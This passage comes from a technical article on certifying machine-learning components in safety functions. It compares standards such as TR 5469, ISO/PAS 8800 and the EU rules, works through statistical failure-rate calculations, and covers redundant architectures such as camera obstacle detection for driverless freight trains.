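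*Tool qualification for high risk AI applications*, from the software firm Validas, interprets A2 as covering AI that helps with perception while a conventional algorithm makes the final decision. On that reading, the robot and the press camera would both be A2 rather than A1. A manufacturer could then lower the usage level by putting a few lines of ordinary code between the network and the brake, even though a hand that the network missed would still be crushed. The annex's reading is more sensible, because the final decision can be no better than the information it relies on. The choice may matter little in practice, since the table has the same entries for A1 and A2.

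The proposal by Diemert and colleagues would treat the two presses differently, because the SIL is one of its inputs. Other changes to the machine also affect the two schemes differently:

| Change | TR 5469 | AI-SIL |
|---|---|---|
| The press can amputate a hand instead of bruising a finger | No change | More demanding, because the SIL rises |
| The press stands in an open workshop instead of an enclosed booth | No change, unless a needed method is no longer available | More demanding, because the inputs vary more |
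| A light curtain takes over the stop function and the network only slows the press | Usage level falls from A1 to C | Changes only if the network's function gets a different SIL |

For the large press, the developers would need to know whether they have methods for justifying the network and how rigorously to apply them. TR 5469 would help only with the first question. An AI-SIL would indicate the rigour required, but a high level is of little help if nobody knows how to establish one of the properties the network needs.

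### Aircraft and cars

In aviation and the car industry, the hazard still determines the level, and the new documents for AI mainly concern the evidence.

For aircraft, the engineering body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint document, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Pai (2023) describes it as guidance on the process for developing aeronautical products that contain AI. SAE and EUROCAE want aviation regulators to accept it as a way of complying with the rules. The first issue covers only supervised, offline learning, meaning the component learns from labelled examples and stops learning before it enters service. TR 5469 has a similar restriction, although many networks that stop learning before release did not learn from labels alone.

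The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also grades AI by how it divides work with people. In its 2020 roadmap, Level 1 AI assists a human, Level 2 AI works with one, and Level 3 AI acts more autonomously. Outside aviation, slides from ISA (2024) use EASA's levels to explain AI to the process industry, and *Characterisation of AI* (2026), from the UK's nuclear regulator ONR, proposes its own autonomy levels.

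A component's level of autonomy is a poor substitute for a hazard rating. An assistant that suggests a wrong altitude to a pilot is relatively harmless if the pilot has time to check other instruments. In a steep descent near the ground, the same advice could be as dangerous as a wrong command from an autopilot. An autonomy grade shows where a human could step in, but engineers still have to find out whether the human would notice the error in time.

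For cars, analysts calculate the ASIL without considering the technology. They rate severity from S1 to S3, exposure from E1 to E4 and controllability from C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control. In the ratings table that *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* reproduces, the sum of the three numbers determines the ASIL. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and a lower total gives no ASIL.

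If a braking failure could kill someone (S3) in a situation that drivers meet very often (E4) and can hardly control (C3), the scores add up to 10 and the function is rated ASIL D. If most drivers could prevent the accident, controllability falls to C2 and the rating falls to ASIL C. The rating is the same whether a hand-written program or a neural network operates the brakes. Developers can also lower the exposure by restricting where the car drives, for example to dry and sunny regions.

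ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems. It gives developers a safety life cycle for AI and a way to classify errors by their effect on safety. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example. Developers begin with a complete and consistent set of safety requirements for the AI system, then refine them as they learn from development.

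Letting developers revise the requirements during development is more realistic than expecting a full specification at the start. Developers of a pedestrian detector may not think of people carrying umbrellas until the network misses one, and they can then add the case to the requirements. But they could also weaken a requirement that the network keeps failing. An assessor therefore has to check why each requirement changed and compare the final set with the original hazard.

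| Scheme | What it grades | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| TR 5469, usage level | The AI's role in the system | A1 to D |
| TR 5469, technology class | Whether engineers have methods for checking it | I to III |
| Diemert and colleagues | The hazard, through the SIL, and the complexity of the task | AI-SIL |
| EASA's roadmap | How people and AI divide the work | 1 to 3 |
| ARP6983 | No new grade for the hazard; guidance on the evidence | Existing design assurance levels |
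| ISO/PAS 8800 | No new grade for the hazard; guidance on the evidence | Existing ASILs |

Frontier AI developers have their own tiers, such as AI Safety Levels, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) treats as a possible analogue of SILs.

### From technical report to specification

A company that wants a certificate for a learned safety component has few options. Practical certification schemes for AI are still scarce, according to *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the certification company TÜV Austria and its partners.

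The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to bring the ideas in TR 5469 closer to a standard. It is a technical specification, which, unlike a technical report, can contain requirements that a product either meets or fails. Part 1 covers requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to BSI, the working group brings together the ISO/IEC committee for AI and the IEC committee for functional safety. The series covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. It applies to all types of AI but goes into detail only on machine learning.

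Part 3 was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, which relies on the series, has no route for Class III technology, so the main standard would have the same gap as the TR 5469 table.

### What EU law requires

The EU adopted the Machinery Regulation in 2023, and it applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess conformity themselves for most machines, but the regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

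For the press, this means that the manufacturer of a self-evolving camera system must get an outside assessment. A light curtain that detects people is also on the regulation's list of higher-risk products, but its manufacturer can avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before deployment. On a broad reading it does, because its behaviour evolved during training. On a narrow reading, the term covers only components that keep changing in use. TR 5469 rules out those components at levels A1 to C, so the networks that engineers are most likely to put into safety functions are frozen ones, which the narrow reading would exempt. One argument for the narrow reading is that a component that keeps learning is harder to validate, because its behaviour can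 move away from what its developers tested. An argument for the broad reading is that even a frozen image network has parameters too complex for anyone to review.

The answer can also affect a manufacturer's duties under the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by listed EU laws and that product needs an independent conformity assessment. According to *Artificial Intelligence & Safety*, by the safety consultancy NewTec, manufacturers must then run risk and quality management systems, manage the data for training, validation and testing, and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

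NewTec says these duties apply from 2 August 2027, the date in the act as adopted. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date for AI in products, to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the date before planning around it.

Neither law sets a maximum failure rate. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", so the manufacturer of the press camera has to work out how often the camera may fail to detect a hand.

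## Setting and demonstrating a failure rate

Braband and Schäbe, in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose a way to work out how often the press camera can be allowed to miss a hand. A trained network will make some errors however carefully its developers work. Braband and Schäbe would therefore treat these errors like the failures of a relay and give the network part of the function's budget for random dangerous failures. Developers must then set the network's share and show that the network stays within it.

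Under the definitions in IEC 61508, errors such as a missed hand are systematic failures rather than random ones, because a network that has stopped learning normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. The randomness comes from which images arrive. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes ordinary programs in the same way. A program is either correct or incorrect, but its surroundings supply inputs unpredictably, so its errors occur like random events. The failure rate therefore depends on both the network and its surroundings, and the same network can have different rates in two factories.

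### Splitting the budget

Braband and Schäbe illustrate their idea with a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measurement. In each group, the measurement follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. To make this concrete, let the measurement be the pressure in a pipe. Leaking pipes are "left" and tend to have lower readings, and intact pipes are "right". The classifier reports a leak if the reading is at or below a threshold z. The dangerous error is a leaking pipe with a reading above z, which has the probability

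α = 1 − Φ((z − m) ÷ σ).

Here m is the mean reading for leaking pipes, σ is the standard deviation of those readings, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x.

Braband and Schäbe give half of the SIL 1 limit of 0.1 to the hardware and half to the classifier. The split doesn't have to be even, and more reliable hardware would leave more of the limit for the classifier.

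Developers don't know m and σ and have to estimate them from a sample of leaks. They therefore calculate an upper limit for each, which the true value exceeds with a probability of only γ. In the worst case, the classifier fails whenever either limit is wrong, so its share of the budget has to cover both kinds of error:

0.05 = α + 2γ.

Braband and Schäbe choose α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. Once the data have been collected, each limit is either right or wrong. As they acknowledge, treating γ as the probability that a particular limit is wrong therefore requires a Bayesian interpretation, in which probability expresses a degree of belief.

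Their formulas for the means contain a slip. A leak is more likely to go unnoticed if leaking pipes have higher readings than the sample suggests, so the calculation needs an upper limit for the "left" mean. The text of the paper asks for one, but the formulas give a lower limit for "left" and an upper limit for "right", which would make the classifier look safer than the data justify. For n leaks with sample mean m̂ and sample spread s, the correct limits are

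m_upper = m̂ + t × s ÷ √n

σ_upper = s × √((n − 1) ÷ χ²).

t and χ² come from the t and chi-squared distributions with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which describe how much means and standard deviations vary from sample to sample. A t-distributed variable exceeds t with probability γ, and a chi-squared variable falls below χ² with probability γ. The threshold is z = m_upper + 1.96 × σ_upper, because 2.5 percent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.96 standard deviations above its mean.

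The table shows the result for a sample with mean 0 and spread 1. In the last column, intact pipes are assumed to have a mean of 4 and a spread of 1.

| What developers know about leaks | Threshold z | Intact pipes reported as leaking |
|---|---|---|
| The exact mean and spread | 1.96 | 2% |
| A sample of 1,000 | 2.13 | 3% |
| A sample of 20 | 3.58 | 34% |

With only 20 leaks to learn from, the classifier can still stay within its budget, but it raises a false alarm for a third of the intact pipes.

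Braband and Schäbe leave SIL 4 as an exercise. At that level, the whole function may fail once in 10,000 demands, and with the same proportions α is 0.000025. A sample of 1,000 leaks gives a threshold of 4.61, compared with 4.06 if the mean and spread were known. The sample thus seems to support a claim about an error that happens once in 40,000 leaks, though it would probably not contain one. The rest of the support comes from assuming that the readings follow a bell curve far out into its tail. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it takes the true model as known, which is not the case for photographs of hands.

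### From a SIL to a miss rate

The press camera's function acts often, so its budget is a number of dangerous failures per hour, which has to be converted into a probability of missing a hand. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, take a formula for this from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people. The probability P of a safe output has to satisfy

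P > 1 − L ÷ D,

where L is the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of demands per hour.

If a hand gets in the way of the large press four times an hour, SIL 3 permits the stop function to miss at most 10⁻⁷ ÷ 4 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of these hands, or one in 40 million. Morikawa and Matsubara give the same figure for performance class E, which the specification assigns to SIL 3. On the bench press, which needs only SIL 1, the function could miss one hand in 400,000 at the same rate of four an hour. If half of the allowed failure rate were assigned to the hardware, the network could miss only half as many hands in both cases.

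Morikawa and Matsubara apply the method to a network that estimates distances, like the one in the warehouse robot. If its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and only overestimates are dangerous, a safety margin of 5.45 standard deviations, or about 11 cm, keeps the probability of a dangerous error at 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Developers could confirm the standard deviation with a tape measure in an afternoon. But if the network sometimes overlooks a person in grey clothes and reports the distance to the grey wall behind them, the error is several metres, and developers can't estimate how often this happens from a normal distribution fitted to the ordinary errors. Among the five approaches that Morikawa and Matsubara compare, this method ties for the lowest combined score for cost and difficulty, though they note that engineers lack experience with it.

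### How long a failure-free test must be

Without a trustworthy curve, developers can test the component and count its failures. If it fails with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent, it passes n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, developers need a test that a component with failure probability p would pass with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−np) equal to 1 − C gives

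n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ p.

At 95 percent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so n is about 3 ÷ p. If p is a rate per hour, n is the number of hours. The table shows n for the highest failure rate that each SIL permits.

| Level | Demands without a failure (low demand) | Hours without a dangerous failure (high demand or continuous) | Those hours on a single machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 years |
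| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 years |

A component with half the budget needs twice as much testing. The leak classifier, with a share of 0.05, would have to detect 60 leaks without missing one, but its developers would no longer have to assume a bell curve.

For software that is to be justified by its record in use, Braband and Schäbe require 300 million failure-free hours for SIL 4, as in the table, but 3 million for SIL 1, ten times the figure above. Their SIL 1 figure matches a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of the SIL 1 band, while their SIL 4 figure matches the lenient end of the SIL 4 band. They don't explain the difference. Thomas's limit for heroic testing, 10⁻⁴ failures per hour at 99 percent confidence, would take 46,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate, or about five years on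 one machine.

A good component can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate exactly equals the target, it has only a 5 percent chance of passing, and if it is ten times better than the target, it still fails about one time in four. After one failure, developers can extend the test to a total of about 4.7 ÷ p demands and make the same claim if no second failure occurs. For a target of one in 1,000, that means about 4,700 demands instead of 3,000. This works only if they leave the component unchanged, because retraining the network to correct the error produces a new network that has not passed any tests.

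Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, also propose using generalisation error bounds from learning theory. Under such a bound, a model's true error rate is, with high probability, no higher than its measured error rate plus a margin that depends on the amount of data and the model's complexity. Developers could use this upper limit in the hazard analysis, as they do with the failure rate of a relay. Kaindl and Kramer consider this more ambitious than current practice for conventional software.

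For deep networks, however, they report that the bounds still differ from the measured errors by orders of magnitude. General bounds require many samples even in the simplest case, a finished network and a fresh test set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, requires about 1.5 million samples for a margin of 0.001 at 95 percent confidence. The formula for failure-free tests requires 3,000 because it uses the fact that no failure occurred.

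### The limits described in 1993

Two papers from 1993 explain why engineers stopped hoping to demonstrate the highest safety integrity levels by testing. In one, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait over a million years on average for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years on average.

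They also checked whether developers could save time by fixing each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. In earlier experiments with six programs, the failure rate had fallen steadily as developers removed faults. One program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If this trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one would take 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

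Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly on each one, because testing can then be much faster than real use. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. They doubted that this would help in practice, because such systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check every answer.

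The exception is more relevant to image networks, since a computer can process stored photographs quickly. Demonstrating a rate of one missed hand in 40 million takes 120 million photographs of hands, which the network would process in about a day and a half at 1,000 a second. It is harder to collect that many photographs that represent real use and to know which of them the network got wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free record tells an observer about the future. For an observer who knows nothing else about the system, they derived the probability that it will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure:

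probability = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for some time without failure, the chance that it will run equally long again without failure is only one half. After a year without failure, an observer can be 95 percent confident that the system will not fail only for the next 19 days.

To do better, the observer must have good reasons to trust the system before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer who can test a system for only a thousand hours, but wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million without failure, must essentially hold that belief from the start. A good record on earlier projects provides limited support. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds in the next one is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next project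 fails is still one in twelve.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating the software aspects of a SIL 4 system, but Part 7 recognises that such techniques can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Adding what is known before the test

Bayesian inference combines earlier evidence with test results, but it requires a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test. Assessors can rarely justify a full distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the properties of the prior that their evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior with those properties.

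Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the basic theorem. Let ε be the failure probability that the developers aimed for, θ the assessor's confidence that they achieved it, and b the higher failure probability that the system must not exceed. In the least favourable case, the failure probability is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise just above b. After n demands without failure, the confidence that it is at most b is

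θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Suppose the developers aimed for one failure in 10,000 demands and have to demonstrate one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence.

| Confidence before the test that the system meets 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The earlier formula required 3,000 tests. Its confidence level describes how rarely a bad system would pass, not how strongly an assessor should believe in this one, so the two methods' confidence levels are not quite equivalent. The conservative method requires fewer tests than the simple formula only when the assessor already has good reasons for confidence, and it requires more when those reasons are weaker.

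*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised 2025) describes a stronger version for conventional systems. If assessors are 95 percent confident that a system has no faults and it then runs for n hours without failure, they can expect another 10n hours without one. In the simplest form of the calculation, most of this assurance comes from the assessors' initial confidence, which lets them put the system's chance of never failing at 95 percent or more even without a test. The n-hour test raises the worst-case chance of surviving the next 10n hours to about 96 percent. Assessors can't start with that confidence in a network that is already known to get some of its test images wrong.

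The tenfold gain allows a procedure called bootstrapping. A new aircraft system may need a billion failure-free hours over the life of the fleet, but perhaps only 100,000 in its first year, when few copies are flying. Testing for 10,000 hours is enough to begin, and the first year's record then supports the second year. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping from test results alone but accepts it if there is justified confidence beforehand. They agree with him that early users face a higher estimated risk, but consider this ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable.

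A failure during the test changes the result greatly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that intervenes when a car's planned manoeuvre is unsafe. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In the paper's example, an assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the failure probability is about one in 10 billion or less, reaches 95 percent confidence after a long failure-free run, and then sees one failure.

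If the assessor knows which kind of failure occurred but cannot rule out that a good monitor never fails in that way, no amount of further testing restores the 95 percent confidence. If the evidence shows that both kinds of failure must happen occasionally, enough further successes will restore it, but the number needed can be enormous. After an initial run of 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor needs another 10 trillion.

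An assessor whose log records failures but not their kind would calculate a figure about a thousand times smaller. Less detailed data lead to a more optimistic conclusion, even though the method always takes the worst case. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in an earlier paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, that the method is conservative only relative to a particular claim, set of beliefs and statistical model.

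### What the calculation takes for granted

The formulas assume that test demands are independent, but Salako and Zhao give reasons why they often are not. A car may enter conditions in which it makes one mistake after another, and a program whose internal state has become corrupted is more likely to fail again. Test images from the same video are also not independent. If developers cut 3,000 images of hands from 30 clips, and the network either finds the hand throughout a clip or misses it throughout, they have only 30 independent tests. Passing them all supports a failure probability of one in ten (SIL 1) instead of one in 1,000 (SIL 3).

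If an assessor doubts that outcomes are independent, additional failure-free results can reduce confidence. In one example from Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper, the assessor wants to show a failure probability of at most one in 100. The worst-case confidence in that claim first rises as failure-free results accumulate, then falls and eventually approaches zero. A very long run of successes may only mean that conditions stayed easy. For example, a month of successful results from a camera in a brightly lit booth is little evidence of how it will perform on an evening when a lamp fails.

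Test demands must also match the operational profile, the distribution of situations that occur in use. Suppose the press camera misses one bare hand in 10,000 and one gloved hand in 100. If one percent of the hands in the test set wear gloves, the measured miss rate is about one in 5,000. In a workshop where half of operators' hands are gloved, the same camera misses about one hand in 200. Developers who know about gloves can measure the two rates separately and recalculate the total for each workshop, but they can't do this for a factor they haven't thought of.

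Kaindl and Kramer point out that developers often respond to poor results by adding difficult cases to the training data, which may then no longer have the same distribution as the situations in use. Many error bounds rely on the two distributions matching. A separate test set drawn from real use avoids this problem, as long as developers don't keep adjusting the network until it passes that set.

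The record applies only to the version tested. Morikawa and Matsubara note that the "proven in use" route in existing standards requires exactly the same program file and a long record of use, for example a year or more under IEC 61508. If 10,000 presses each ran for 4,000 hours a year, the cameras would accumulate the 30 million hours for SIL 3 in nine months. But people would be relying on the cameras during those nine months, and an update in the eighth month would end the record. Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to carry evidence over to a new version if there is reason to believe it is no worse than the old one. Such reasons are hard to find for a retrained network, which may have become worse at cases it used to handle.

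Finally, someone has to judge correctly whether each output was a failure. If the people who label the photographs overlook one hand in 1,000, and the network overlooks the same hands, the test counts those outputs as correct. The network can then get a perfect score while missing one hand in 1,000, however many photographs the developers use.

When a system intervenes, judging whether it failed can depend on what would have happened otherwise. If a car's monitor brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented an accident or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts reconstruct the outcome without the intervention, partly by simulating how other road users would have reacted. The failure count then depends on the simulation, and Salako and Muhammad's statistical model does not include uncertainty about these judgements.

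### Whether statistics can carry the lower levels

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing alone cannot justify a critical system. They estimate that demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take around 115,000 years of testing. Their argument also applies to much weaker claims, such as one failure in 1,000 demands. Testers must still reproduce the real environment, sample the operational profile accurately and judge every result correctly. They must also show that the future will resemble the past, which requires analysing the system to rule out effects such as errors that build up over time. For conventional software, understanding the design provides both this analysis and the initial confidence used in the Bayesian calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this understanding infeasible at present for learned components.

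Kaindl and Kramer are more optimistic, arguing that measured error rates could eventually support stronger safety cases than those for conventional software, whose developers usually don't calculate any probability. They also cite an informative annex to IEC 61508, under which software built to SIL 1 can qualify for SIL 2 after enough successful use. Braband and Schäbe fall between the two positions. They want the network's errors included in the failure budget. Because they find the required hours hard to accumulate in practice, they also require an analysis of the model.

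The disagreement is smaller at the lower levels. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that, for systems of modest criticality, test results and operating experience can make a plausible case when combined with "modest analyses to justify assumptions". Much of that analysis concerns the network's data and conditions of use rather than the network itself. Engineers can find out how many operators wear gloves, whether two photographs come from the same clip and how often labellers disagree without understanding the network's parameters. Random sampling also works for a system whose logic is completely opaque, because the calculation uses only the outcomes.

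Understanding the design matters most when conditions change. An engineer can read the blade interlock's program and see that its decision doesn't depend on the lighting, so its tests remain valid when a new lamp is installed. The press camera's network has to be tested again, because nobody can tell from its parameters whether the lighting affects its decision. Statistical evidence is therefore most convincing where conditions are controlled and someone would notice a change.

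Under such conditions, a learned component in a low-demand function at SIL 1 or SIL 2 is a realistic candidate. If the component is allotted half of the failure budget, it must handle 60 independent demands without a failure at SIL 1 or 600 at SIL 2, which developers can often stage. SIL 3 requires 6,000, and the quality of the sample and the labels becomes critical. For functions in frequent use, the same share of the budget requires 600,000 hours without a failure even at SIL 1, which is feasible for a large fleet but not for a single prototype. The camera on the large press would have to detect 240 million hands without a miss. Its manufacturer has a better chance of success if it reduces what the network must achieve, for instance by letting a light curtain take over the stop function.

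## Architectures that limit what the learned part must achieve

A light curtain can take over the large press's stop function because it reacts to anything that breaks its beams and does not have to recognise a hand. Where no such device exists, designers can combine several imperfect detectors that rarely miss the same thing. Clause 10 of TR 5469 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition) covers both approaches and gives preference to an architecture that tolerates failures over one that relies only on better AI.

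### A conventional function that supervises the AI

Suppose an AI controller adjusts the heating of the chemical reactor to increase its output. TR 5469 describes two ways for a conventional function to keep the controller safe. The function can switch to a backup when something goes wrong, or limit the AI's commands all the time.

Switching requires a backup that works without AI, such as a simpler controller or cutting the power, and a monitor that determines when to switch. The monitor can examine the AI's inputs, outputs or internal state.

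An input monitor compares the current readings with the training data. If the reactor never ran above 200 °C during training, nobody knows how the controller will behave at 230 °C. Separate limits for each reading are not enough, because the training data may include high temperatures and low flow rates but never both at once. For images, which have thousands or millions of values, TR 5469 states that simple limits are unlikely to find such gaps and suggests statistical anomaly detection. These methods still have trouble with images altered very slightly to mislead the network.

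An output monitor compares the AI's command with a known limit or with another model's prediction. It can catch a bad command whether or not the input was unusual. An internal-state monitor uses the network's own signs of uncertainty, but classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Developers therefore have to check, for example, that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time.

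The monitor must also act while the backup can still reach a safe state. Suppose the vessel's limit is 10 bar, the pressure can rise by 0.2 bar a second, and the shutdown takes five seconds to work. The pressure can then rise by 1 bar during the shutdown, so the monitor has to switch at 9 bar. Control engineers generalise this with barrier functions, which define a set of states from which the conventional controller can always keep the system safe. When the AI brings the system to the edge of that set, the conventional controller takes over.

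Instead of switching, designers can use a safety cage, in which a conventional function calculates the range of acceptable commands for each situation and limits the AI's command to that range. If the range is too narrow, the limited command is always at the edge of the range and the AI does not benefit the plant.

In both designs, engineers can build the supervising function by the ordinary rules and give it the full SIL. The AI still affects how often that function has to act, as at usage level C. TR 5469 also allows a learned monitor, for example a smaller network trained to predict when the main one is wrong. Developers then have to show that the two are sufficiently independent and provide evidence for the monitor as well.

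### Where no simple check exists

The reactor is easy to supervise because a pressure gauge measures the hazard directly, whereas no gauge measures whether a person is standing on a railway track. A conventional supervisor can keep a driverless train within its speed limit and apply the brakes once a detector reports an obstacle, but it cannot detect an obstacle that the detector has missed. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) states that traditional automation alone is not sufficient for this task.

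Some operators avoid the problem by changing the surroundings. Driverless metros have run for decades behind platform doors and on secured tracks, where unexpected obstacles are rare enough to ignore. On an ordinary railway, the train has to detect obstacles itself and tell whether they are on its own track or on the next one, where braking would be unnecessary. The check then needs much the same perception as the function it checks, so designers use several detectors that work differently.

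### What independence is worth

Suppose two detectors each miss one obstacle in 100, and the train brakes if either reports an obstacle. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause, such as a type of obstacle absent from both sets of training images. Both detectors then miss one obstacle in 1,000 for that reason. The remaining misses, 0.009 for each detector, coincide with probability 0.000081. The total probability that both miss an obstacle is 0.001081, or about one in 900. A third detector with the same weakness would improve this only to about one in 1,000, because it would miss the same obstacles.

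Two networks trained on the same photographs can share errors, because neither learns about situations the photographs omit and both learn from the same wrong labels. Image classifiers trained on the same data tend to get the same images wrong more often than they would by chance, even if their designs differ. TR 5469 therefore recommends varying the teams, labelling rules, problem formulation, training data, sensors, hardware and type of AI. It mentions metrics for diversity, but gives no figure for how much any of these measures reduces shared errors.

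Conventional software has the same difficulty. In their 1993 paper on life-critical software, Butler and Finelli also examined systems that combine separately written programs. They concluded that experiments cannot confirm that such programs fail independently at the very low failure rates required.

### Obstacle detection for a driverless freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates whether a freight train with nobody on board could meet SIL 3 using cameras alone. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) develops the analysis further. The train runs at no more than 120 km/h on open track because the researchers found no reliable failure figures for camera systems at higher speeds. Signalling keeps other trains away,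 so the detector only has to find other obstacles, such as people, fallen trees and cars on level crossings.

In the safety-critical part of this train, only perception uses AI. It sends a conventional SIL 4 controller a message that the track is clear or that there is an obstacle at a certain distance. The controller then chooses between the normal and the emergency brakes. If the detector reports that it has a fault, the controller can slow the train, hand it to a remote operator or wait for a driver to board.

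The dangerous failure is reporting a clear track when there is an obstacle. The tolerable rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, on the grounds that a collision endangers fewer people on a freight train than on a passenger train. This argument may not hold for trains carrying dangerous goods, in which case the researchers would put a driver back on the train.

They assume that an obstacle, or a period of poor camera images, occurs twice every 24 hours. The detector may therefore miss a share of

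10⁻⁷ ÷ (2 ÷ 24) = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶,

or about one in 830,000. Published results suggested that neither neural networks nor conventional image processing missed fewer than 2 percent of obstacles, and the main calculation assumes 4 percent.

The design closes this gap with redundancy. Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing, although two differently trained networks are also possible. A voter reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. If the channels report different distances, it passes on the shorter one, and if they contradict each other for long, it also reports a fault. The design uses three such modules, and the train stops unless all three report a clear track.

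Peleska and colleagues modelled a module as a Markov chain, a set of states with a rate for each transition between them, which also covers faults in the sensors, wiring and voter. These faults turned out to matter little. The result is almost exactly the product of the channels' miss rates:

| Design | Share of obstacles missed | Dangerous failures per hour | Level by rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
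| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | Too high for SIL 1 |
| One module (two channels) | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | Too high for SIL 1 |
| Two modules | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| Three modules | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Better than SIL 4 requires |

(Gleirscher and colleagues gave 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, which does not follow from their own inputs. The later report has the figure in the table.)

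With three modules, the calculated rate of dangerous failures is almost 300 times lower than the target. This design reduces availability, because a false alarm in any of the six channels can stop the train. The researchers would like to let two modules outvote the third. At a miss rate of 4 percent, this would produce about 6 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is too many. To meet the target, each channel would have to miss no more than about 2.5 percent of obstacles.

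### Testing the network's miss rate

The calculation depends on knowing that a channel really misses about 4 percent. To establish this to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9 percent confidence, testers need a random sample of 367,702 images. Peleska and colleagues consider such a sample insufficient. Images that look different to people may be alike for the network, so testers cannot show that the images are independent or that they exercise all the relevant parts of the network.

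They propose dividing the possible images into classes. Two images belong to the same class if testers can change one into the other through small steps that never change the network's result. Testers estimate the miss rate by adding up the probabilities of the classes whose obstacles the network misses. To be safe, they also add the probability that an obstacle belongs to a class they have not found, plus a margin for sampling error.

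To check for undiscovered classes, the researchers use the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets a collector must buy to get every type of coupon. Testers draw random obstacle images until every known class has appeared, and repeat this many times. They then calculate how many draws would very probably reveal one more class if it existed. If no new class appears within that many draws, they conclude that their list is complete.

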